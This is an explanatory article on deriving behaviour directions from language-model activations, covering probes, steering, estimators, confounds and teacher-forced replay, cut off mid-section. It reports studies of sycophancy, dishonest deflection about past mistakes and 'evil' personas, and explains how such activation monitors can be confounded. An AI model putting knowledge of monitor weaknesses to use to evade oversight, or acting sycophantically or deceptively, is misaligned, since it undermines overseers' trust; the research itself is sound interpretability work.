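# Estimating behaviour directions in language models from activations, and their confounds

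## What is a behaviour direction?

A behaviour direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers compute from a language model's internal states to track how strongly the model shows a disposition. Examples include sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth), deception, and emotional tones such as hostility. Researchers use these vectors to monitor a model while it writes, to find training data that would change its character, and to strengthen or weaken a behaviour without retraining. They usually compute the vector by running two sets of texts through the model, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and taking the difference between the internal states they produce. That difference also includes the effects of anything else that distinguishes the two sets, which is the source of most disputes about behaviour directions.

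### Activations and projection

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, a small network that handles one token at a time, combines and enriches that information. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as a mind, describes the residual stream as one high-dimensional space in which the token's vector moves a little at every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector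 into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the end of a reply contains some information about the whole conversation up to that point. It also contains information about the tokens likely to come next (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*), so it makes sense to look for something as diffuse as a disposition in a single vector.

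For an example in three dimensions, let the direction be w = (2, 1, 2) and the activation h = (4, 1, 0). Multiplying the numbers pair by pair and summing gives the dot product, h · w = 8 + 1 + 0 = 9. Dividing by the length of w, which is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the projection of h onto w, also 3. Geometrically, a perpendicular dropped from h to the line through w lands 3 units along it. A second activation, (1, 2, −2), also has length 3, but its dot product with w is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so none of it lies along w. If w is a good sycophancy direction, the text that produced the first activation is more sycophantic than the text that produced the second.

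### Reading and writing

Everything described so far is reading, which means the researcher computes a score without intervening in the model. The score can be a projection or the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name "probe" to Alain and Bengio in 2017. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight and sum the results, so their weights also form a direction.

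Writing means changing the activations while the model runs. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αw. With α = 1, the example activation becomes (6, 2, 2) and its projection rises from 3 to 6; a negative α lowers the projection. The model continues from the altered activation, and the researcher examines the text it produces. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when a sycophancy vector was added, but declined to recommend the diet when the same vector was subtracted.

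Ablation removes the activation's component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists a common formula for this among its basic operations: h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the example, this subtracts (9/9) × (2, 1, 2) and leaves (2, 0, −2), whose projection onto w is zero. If the model needed that component to produce the behaviour, the behaviour should weaken.

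The standard measure of how well a direction reads a behaviour is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, defines it this way. Suppose two sycophantic replies score 3 and 1, and two frank replies score 2 and 0. The sycophantic reply scores higher in three of the four possible sycophantic-frank pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't explain why one text scores above another.

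### Where the practice came from

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2023 several groups applied similar arithmetic to the activations of large language models. Activation Addition used a single pair of contrasting prompts. It subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer and added the result back during generation (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). In October, Zou and colleagues described a wider programme called representation engineering, which included directions for honesty, emotion and power-seeking. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which used hundreds of pairs to average out noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same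 multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automated most of the work. According to Lambert, the user supplies only a trait's name and description. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), some to bring the trait out and some to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations over the two sets of answers. Projecting the activation at the last token of a new prompt onto this vector predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply, before the model writes it.

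The method is now in routine use. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it to audit open models for 53 traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted working vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after 0.22% of its pretraining, and vectors from very early in training still steered the finished chat model. These vectors almost certainly affect behaviour, but it is harder to establish what they measure.

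### What else the vector can contain

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred sycophantic replies and a few hundred frank ones, and the sycophantic replies are all long and full of words like "brilliant" and "fantastic". The difference between the average activations of the two sets then mixes sycophancy with length and vocabulary. This direction may perfectly separate new texts of the same kind, but miss a curt reply that endorses a user's wrong sum and flag a long, warm reply that is accurate. Length is a confound here, meaning a property that differs between the two sets along with the behaviour and could produce the direction by itself. Whether the praise words are also a confound depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) observes that agreement and praise can each occur without the other, so praise is a confound for a researcher studying false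 agreement but not for one studying flattery.

A direction can separate texts with the target property from those without it perfectly and still respond to a nuisance property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be 1 when a text has the target property and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for the nuisance property. Compare two scores, T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Under the mixed score, T + αN, every text with the target property gets at least 1, and every text without it gets at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1, but only the mixed score changes when N changes and T does not.

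Klein then measured how often this happens in practice. In one test the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, the nuisance was whether it praised the food, and the two matched in nine out of ten training examples. Klein kept the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best one, and edited reviews so that only the opinion of the food changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews, depending on the probe. A further experiment traced the effect mostly to correlations in the training data. Writing in the first person has no link to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but when Klein resampled the training data to create one, the probes picked it up. Without that correlation, most of the systematic effect went away. Researchers can therefore often remove a confound they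 have identified by changing the dataset, but confounds nobody has identified remain.

Three of the six common confounds are the eliciting prompt, the format and the length of the text. Researchers often elicit a behaviour by asking for it, so the direction they find can depend on how they asked. In tests of whether models detect that they are being evaluated, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that directions from the same pair of prompt framings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), while directions from different framings had a similarity of only 0.3749. In the multiple-choice data of Panickssery and colleagues, the activations always separated by answer letter, "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. Length can affect measures that seem to be about meaning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never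 Notices* (2026), a count of hedging words such as "maybe" predicted whether a model had solved a maths problem with an AUROC of 0.807 (0.5 is chance), which fell to 0.474 after a correction for output length.

Topic is a confound when the behaviour appears more often on some subjects or questions than on others. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, warn that a direction for caving in to a user's objections may instead separate hard questions from easy ones, so they compare only replies to the same question. Authorship is a confound when one model or person wrote the texts with the behaviour and another wrote the rest. It tends to introduce a difference in length too, because some generators write longer answers than others, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) notes. Word choice is the most basic of the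 six confounds, because a probe can do well just by memorising which words occur. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason researchers introduced control tasks with random labels. Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against it by varying the wording of their praise and adding phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which look like praise but are not.

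### Predicting, representing, causing

People who work with behaviour directions make three different claims about them, and they slide easily from one to another.

The weakest claim about a direction is that it predicts a label. A good AUROC on held-out texts is enough to support this claim, and a confounded direction can achieve that.

If a direction represents the behaviour, its score should change when the behaviour changes and everything else stays fixed, and should stay the same when only the length or wording changes. Similarly, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reserves the term "strong decodability" for cases where a probe still works, without retraining, on inputs the experimenter has deliberately altered.

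The claim that a direction causes the behaviour is about the model's own computation, so evidence for it has to come from changing the activations. Zou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of such evidence. Stimulating or suppressing the activity along the direction tests whether it affects the behaviour, removing it tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it after complete removal tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

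A direction can predict a behaviour even when removing it has no measurable effect on that behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil studied what happens when a model answers a factual question correctly and the user then objects. Before collecting data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the bar for a usable direction. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.710, but ablating it did not reduce how often the model switched to a wrong answer (an estimated rise of 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to +4.8). In Qwen2.5-7B the direction reached 0.778, and ablating it cut the switch rate by 4.8 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, so most of the behaviour remained.

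A direction can also change the behaviour it is named after without being specific to that behaviour. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing replies in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and steered the model with it. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had sided with whatever the user said, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only false or debatable claims would not have shown the second drop.

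Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic from genuine agreement more cleanly. Their vectors for the two were almost at right angles in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, and steering along one barely changed the other. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of texts. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones as separate behaviours. The layer may also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the early layers of their model represented agreement without distinguishing the two kinds.

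## How is a direction computed from two sets of texts?

The arithmetic that turns two sets of texts into a direction is short enough to do by hand. Getting the texts takes most of the work and is where most mistakes happen.

### From prompts to a vector

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B. One of these vectors is for "evil", which they define as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people out of malice. They worked with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as a chat assistant. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers instead wrote pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In one description of each pair, Alex wants to cause harm, and in the other he promotes human wellbeing. Each prompt combines a description with a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's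 lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, and the model continues the text. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 prompts with a harmful Alex and 100 with a benevolent one.

Output was limited to 64 tokens per prompt because a base model has not learned to stop at the end of an answer. Most continuations probably ran to that limit, which would make the evil and benign sets almost equal in length. Chat models stop when they finish an answer, so the same method does not prevent a difference in length between their sets.

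A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the intended character and, separately, on coherence. The researchers kept only texts that scored above 50 on both. Without this filter, a continuation in which the cruel Alex returns the wallet would stay in the evil set and bring the two averages closer together. Human raters agreed with the judge about 91% of the time, but the comparison used only pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Such pairs are easy to tell apart, so the result doesn't show how good the judge is near the cutoff of 50. A better sign is that the vectors hardly changed when another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced the judge. For each of the four traits studied, the old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

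Sometimes a model produces no positive texts to filter. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil replies, so the researchers had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

Each surviving continuation has one activation per token, which pooling then reduces to a single vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over the tokens the model generated and leave out the prompt, though the description of Alex in the prompt still affects the result through attention. Other researchers pool differently, which can affect what a probe detects. Panickssery and colleagues used only the token with the answer letter. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) averaged over all the tokens in a set at once, so longer replies counted for more.

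After pooling, the researcher averages the vectors in each set and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average over texts with the behaviour and μ⁻ the average over texts without it. This is the difference in means.

Every layer has its own activations and therefore its own w. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 for three of their traits and layer 20 for humour, because earlier work had found that middle-to-late layers steer best. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared layers in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked best around layer 13. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) may offer a way to choose a layer with less computation. It measures how well a linear readout recovers a concept from the activations. The peak value for a concept predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations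 of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Both approaches favour vectors that strongly affect the output, but such vectors need not be specific to the behaviour, as with Buchan's agreement vector.

### The same trait in three formats

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also varied how they elicited evil. Besides the description of Alex, they tried dialogue, in which the prompt ends just before Alex's next line, and narration, in which the model continues a short story. In these two formats, examples established the character. The vectors from any two formats had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but all three vectors still made the model's text more evil. Control vectors, which were either random or computed from shuffled labels, had almost no effect.

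| Format of the extraction texts | Pairs that passed the filter | Average rise in evil score (0–100) | Average coherence under steering (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Narration | 28% | 12.2 | 71.6 |

The ranking is uncertain because the dialogue vector went from having the weakest average effect to the strongest when the researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek as the judge.

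Two vectors with a cosine near 0.5 can still have a lot in common. If each is the sum of a shared component and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.49 between them means that each has a cosine of 0.7 with the shared component (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The remainder could come from the format or from the style of the examples, since GPT-5.1 drafted the dialogues and an uncensored version of Llama 3 drafted the stories. It could also reflect a different kind of evil. Steering with the description vector produced more attacks in response to a perceived challenge, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. Some of the dialogue vector's remainder may be noise, because so few dialogues passed the filter.

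A repeat of the experiment on another base model, Apertus-8B, suggests that format is at least part of the explanation. In every test format, the vector from that format had the strongest effect of the three. On narration prompts, for instance, the narration vector had an effect of 21.3 points and the dialogue vector 5.3. OLMo-3 did not show this pattern.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found in a chat model that seven kinds of prompt gave vectors for the same behaviours with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. No kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. So several different vectors can steer towards the same trait, and we can't conclude from successful steering that a vector's direction is the right one.

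### Pairs, classifiers and principal components

Difference in means is the simplest of several estimators, or formulas for getting a direction from activations. If the texts come in matched pairs, the researcher can instead subtract within each pair and then average:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Averaging the differences between paired texts gives the same vector as subtracting one set's average from the other's. As Braun notes, how the texts are paired doesn't affect the vector. Pairing helps by changing the data. Two replies to the same question share a topic, and the subtraction cancels whatever the pair shares, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It cannot cancel a property that differs in the same way in every pair. If each sycophantic reply is 50 words longer than its frank partner, the vector will also reflect that difference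 in length.

Im and Li prove that when the same vector v is added to every negative activation h⁻ to move it to its positive partner h⁺, the mean difference gives the smallest average squared error, E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = E(h⁺ − h⁻). But this error is measured against the whole positive activation, including its confounds.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, starts from classification instead:

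P(behaviour | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The resulting w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* rescales every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before training. This affects the direction, because a weight of wⱼ on a rescaled coordinate is equivalent to a weight of wⱼ/sⱼ on the original one, where sⱼ is the original coordinate's standard deviation.

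Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

In this formula, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations spread around their own set's average and which coordinates vary together. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the criterion behind the formula, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The formula finds the direction with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. When the coordinates vary independently within each set, LDA divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's within-class variance. When the spread is equal in all directions, LDA and the mean difference point the same way.

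Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason to leave out the covariance correction. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. If the second feature varies in the data, logistic regression tilts w away from the second direction to classify better, so w no longer points along truth. They therefore recommend the plain mean difference for finding the truth direction. They apply a covariance correction when they know the covariance of the texts they want to classify, for instance when those texts come from the same source as the training data.

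Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, whatever the cause of the variation. Researchers run it on the activations or, as Zou and colleagues did, on the differences between paired activations. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, which is the ideal case, the differences would not vary and PCA would find no direction.

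### A behaviour axis and a length axis

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, one for sycophancy and one for length, which vary independently within each set. The sycophantic set averages 2 units higher on sycophancy and 3 units higher on length, so the estimated sycophancy direction, the mean difference, is (2, 3). It points more towards length than towards sycophancy, and its cosine with the sycophancy axis is 2/√(4 + 9) = 0.55.

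Suppose the variance within each set is 1 for sycophancy and 9 for length. Both sets then contain short and long replies, so length is a poor guide to which set a reply belongs to. LDA divides each difference in means by the corresponding variance, which gives (2/1, 3/9) = (2, 0.33). This direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the sycophancy axis, so the length confound is almost gone.

With variances of 9 and 1, the same formula gives (2/9, 3/1) = (0.22, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.07, so the LDA direction now almost entirely reflects length. Such variances could arise if the flattery ranged from mild to shameless while the texts within each set were all about the same length.

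PCA on all the activations together instead gives more weight to the axis with more variance. If the two sets are the same size, their averages lie at ±(1, 1.5) from the overall average. In the first case, the total variances are therefore 1 + 1² = 2 and 9 + 1.5² = 11.25, the covariance is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the first principal component runs almost along the length axis.

| Cosine with the sycophancy axis | Variances (1, 9) | Variances (9, 1) |
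|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| LDA | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| PCA on all activations | 0.16 | 0.98 |

No formula is best in both columns, and a researcher can't tell from the activations which column applies. The calculation doesn't use the labels "sycophancy" and "length". Accuracy doesn't show which column applies either. Along the LDA direction, the two sets are 2.2 standard deviations apart in the first column and 3.1 in the second, so the length detector is the better classifier.

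Only the design of the data can tell the two axes apart. If the researcher matches the two sets for length, the mean difference becomes (2, 0), and both the difference in means and LDA return the sycophancy axis whatever the variances are. (PCA would still return the length axis in the first case.)

### Which estimator works best?

The two LDA results also show why reading a behaviour from activations and steering it can need different vectors. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the translation that carries negative activations to positive ones from the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. The two coincide if the behaviour is uncorrelated with other features, but can otherwise differ. The difference in means estimates the translation, while a classifier estimates the perpendicular vector. One would therefore expect the difference in means to steer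 better, even where the classifier reads the behaviour just as well.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in two Gemma-2 models. For each of 500 concepts, they computed directions from 144 texts, then tested how well each direction detected the concept in new text and steered the model's output. An AI judge scored the steered text from 0 to 2, based on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

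| Estimator | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe matched the mean difference at detection but scored less than half as high at steering. Length can't explain the gap, because the researchers scaled all these directions to the same length and tuned the steering strength for each method and concept. None of the three methods steered well compared with asking the model to include the concept, which scored 0.894. The detection scores may also be too high for all three, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negative ones, so the texts differed in authorship as well as concept. Many of the concepts were things like the Golden Gate Bridge, which are very different from dispositions such as sycophancy.

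Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in Llama-2-7B-Chat. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat the classifier and both forms of PCA for all of them. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 85.7% with the mean difference, 79.5% with the classifier and 64.3% with PCA on the pair differences. In plots of the corrigibility data, the two sets differed in a direction almost at right angles to the PCA vector, which explains why PCA did badly.

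The mean difference's advantage over the classifier is less certain. The classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction but was much shorter, and Im and Li tried multipliers only up to 3, so part of the gap may come from length. In open-ended answers, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. On questions where the model was already more likely to choose the target answer, adding the mean-difference vector made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility, while adding the classifier's vector made it more likely for all seven.

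The difference in means is a sensible default for steering, and PCA is hard to recommend for either purpose. None of these comparisons tested whether the best-performing vector was free of confounds.

### Predicting whether a vector will steer

Steering tests take a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know from the activations alone whether a vector will work. Braun looked for signs of this in 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, again in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of prompts that ended in opposite answers, then added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the target answer. The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

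One measure that predicted success was directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's own difference and the final vector:

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, w)

If all the pairs differ in the same direction, the agreement is 1. If they differ in many directions, the differences largely cancel, and the final vector describes few of them well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Cancellation also shortens the final vector. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the final vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long.

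Class separation also predicted success. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the projected values and s₊² and s₋² are their variances, so d′ is the gap between the sets in units of their typical spread. The two sets separated cleanly along this line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable. A classifier could still separate the overlapping sets almost completely, so a probe's near-perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that the mean difference will steer.

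Agreement also affects how many texts a researcher needs. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, and the more steerable datasets reached that level with fewer pairs. These cosines are probably a little too high, because Braun drew the smaller samples from the same 500 pairs.

High agreement does not rule out a confound, because Braun's measures test whether the pairs differ consistently, regardless of what differs. If every pair in the two-axis example differed by exactly (2, 3), directional agreement would be a perfect 1, even though the resulting vector would reflect length more than sycophancy.

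Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict the result on separation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including sycophancy, personality traits, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-text answers for each trait. They found no detectable correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the average trait score (Pearson −0.045, p = 0.76; rank −0.122, p = 0.40).

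The two studies measured different things, though. Bas and Novak used a raw difference, without dividing by the spread. They describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the two-axis example, the raw distance between the averages is √13 ≈ 3.6 under both sets of variances, while d′ along the mean difference is 1.4 under the first set and 1.9 under the second.

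Raw distance is also biased. Random error in the two averages makes the estimated difference longer on average, and this error is larger with fewer texts. Bas and Novak saw something similar when they used more examples, as the raw difference shrank but steering improved.

Braun measured success by the change that steering caused, whereas Bas and Novak used the trait score after steering, which can be high simply because the model already shows the trait without steering. Trait scores in Bas and Novak's study also rose and then fell as they increased the steering strength, so the average over strengths could be low even for a vector that works well at the right strength.

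Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its raw length. They don't report d′ or directional agreement, so the result doesn't test either measure. It is also still unclear whether those measures work outside multiple-choice questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the shorter paper from the same project, lists the single model and the multiple-choice format among its limits.

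## What is teacher-forced replay?

In teacher-forced replay, a researcher gives a language model a finished text. The model computes activations for every token as usual, but the next token always comes from the text, whatever the model would have picked. In ordinary generation, the model samples each next token from the probabilities it has computed and appends it to the text. The name comes from a training method in which a network receives the correct previous token as input instead of its own guess.

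Researchers replay a model's own text as well as text from elsewhere. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of how activations change during reasoning, has the model finish an answer and then runs the prompt and answer through the model again. When software returns activations during generation, it can be unclear which activation belongs to which token, and replay avoids this problem. Replay is also fast, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

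### Why replay matches generation

Attention in these models is causal, so no token receives information from later ones. Write hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ for the activation of token t after layer l. Then

hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = Fₗ(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where the model's weights determine the function Fₗ. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position. After the first layer it depends on tokens 1 to t, and each further layer combines vectors that themselves depend on nothing later than token t. So the activation at token t is a function of the weights and the tokens up to t, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, point out for replayed sequences.

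A replay reproduces the activations from generation if it uses the same weights and exactly the same tokens, starting from the first token of the system prompt. Chance affects the activations only through which tokens the model picks. Later tokens in the replayed text can't change the activations of earlier ones.

The match is exact in theory, but in practice the last digits can differ because computers round their results and replay adds numbers in a different order from token-by-token generation. Storage can add more rounding. *The Geometry of Thought*, for instance, stores activations as 16-bit numbers and converts them to 32-bit for analysis. Errors this small should rarely matter for an average over hundreds of tokens.

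### What breaks the match

Any change to the earlier tokens or to the weights can change the activations. In a toy model with one layer, each token is a single number, and the layer adds to it the average of all the numbers so far, including its own. The system prompt is one token with the value 6, the user's question is one token with the value 0, and the reply is two tokens, each with the value 3. The first reply token gets the activation 3 + (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 6, and the second gets 3 + (6 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 6. The table compares these activations with those from replaying the same reply with the opposite system prompt, −6, and with no system prompt.

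| System prompt in the replay | First reply token | Second reply token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −6 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| None | 4.5 | 5 | 4.75 |

If a researcher replays this reply under both system prompts and subtracts the averages, the difference is 3.5. Since the reply is the same both times, the whole "direction" comes from the prompts.

The chat template can have a similar effect. A template is the set of marker tokens that show where each message starts and who wrote it, and the model attends to these markers like any other tokens. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none, so leaving out a system prompt may replace it with the default.

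A less obvious error occurs when the model originally continued a half-written reply, but the researcher replays the continuation as a separate message. The template then adds an end marker and a new header between the two halves, so the model processes the continuation as a new answer.

Replaying a text with other weights, such as those of a fine-tuned version, gives the activations of a different model from the one that wrote it. The activations will also differ from the original ones if the researcher steered the model while it wrote but not during the replay.

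G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how much such changes matter in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They replayed answers to 20 prompts through the model as an assistant message, as a user message and without a template. At each token they computed the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the prediction spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was lowest for the model's own answers in an assistant message. With the base model's weights, the model's own answers no longer had distinctly lower entropy, and the format changed entropy only modestly.

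They also had the instruct model write under one of eight personas, set by the system prompt, and replayed the text under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lowest when the two personas matched. The model computes its predictions from its activations, so the differences in entropy mean the activations differed too.

### Keeping or dropping the eliciting prompt

When researchers ask a model for a behaviour, they must decide whether to keep the request in the replay. If they keep it, the replay reproduces the activations the model had while writing, but those activations also contain the direct influence of the request, as in the toy model.

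Published descriptions don't always make this choice clear. Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for traits such as altruism in Qwen2.5-7B and tested them in economic games in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They combined 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish instructions, for 500 prompts. They ran each response through the model "in teacher-forcing mode" and averaged the activations over the response. They then kept the pairs in which GPT-4.1-mini had rated the altruistic response at 50 or more out of 100 and the selfish one below 50, and took the mean difference in activations at layer 20.

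They don't say in their methods section whether the instruction stayed in the context during replay. If it did, the vector partly reflects being told to be altruistic. Their steering results don't settle this, because successful steering doesn't show what a vector reflects. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give away, steering with the vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55.

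Causal attention can sometimes show whether a replay includes the system prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026) elicits answers under opposite system prompts, replays them and computes three vectors from the activations: one averaged over the prompt, one at the last prompt token and one averaged over the response. The first two can't depend on the response, which comes later. The questions are the same in both sets of answers (apart from any that the quality filter removes from one set), so the prompt activations can differ only if the system prompts are still in the replay. These two vectors therefore reflect the instruction, before the model has started to answer.

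Dropping the prompt has a drawback if the prompt contains facts as well as instructions, because this removes the facts too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) studies honesty about past mistakes. In each scenario, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asks about the mistake. The honest and dishonest system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

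Herbster and colleagues' formula for the replayed activations includes the user's message and the response but no system prompt, which suggests that they dropped it. If so, the replayed text may not have shown that a denial was false, and the direction would have to come from the difference between evasive and frank wording. Steering with the direction did make the model more honest, but a cleaner test would keep the system prompt's description of the mistake and drop only its closing instruction.

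Dropping the prompt removes its direct influence through attention, but the prompt has also shaped the words of the reply. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different random vector, while the copies answered the same 1,000 prompts. They then passed the finished texts through the model and trained a small neural network on the activations to identify which vector had shaped each text. On prompts it had not seen in training, the network scored 99.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Since random vectors with no intended meaning left detectable traces in the text, an explicit instruction to be selfish very probably does too.

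Dropping the prompt may even add a confound. A model told to be cruel is likely to write cruel answers. Without the instruction, it would almost never write those answers, while the kind answers remain ordinary. G. and Lindsey found that activations track how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own predictions. A "cruelty" direction from a replay without prompts could therefore partly measure how unexpected the text is.

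A prompt kept in the replay may have less direct influence later in a long response. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to imitate a copy of itself that had extra help. They compared two kinds of help on the same solutions the model had already written. One copy had a steering vector added to its activations at every position, and the other had a reference solution in its context. They measured how strongly each copy would change the original model's predictions.

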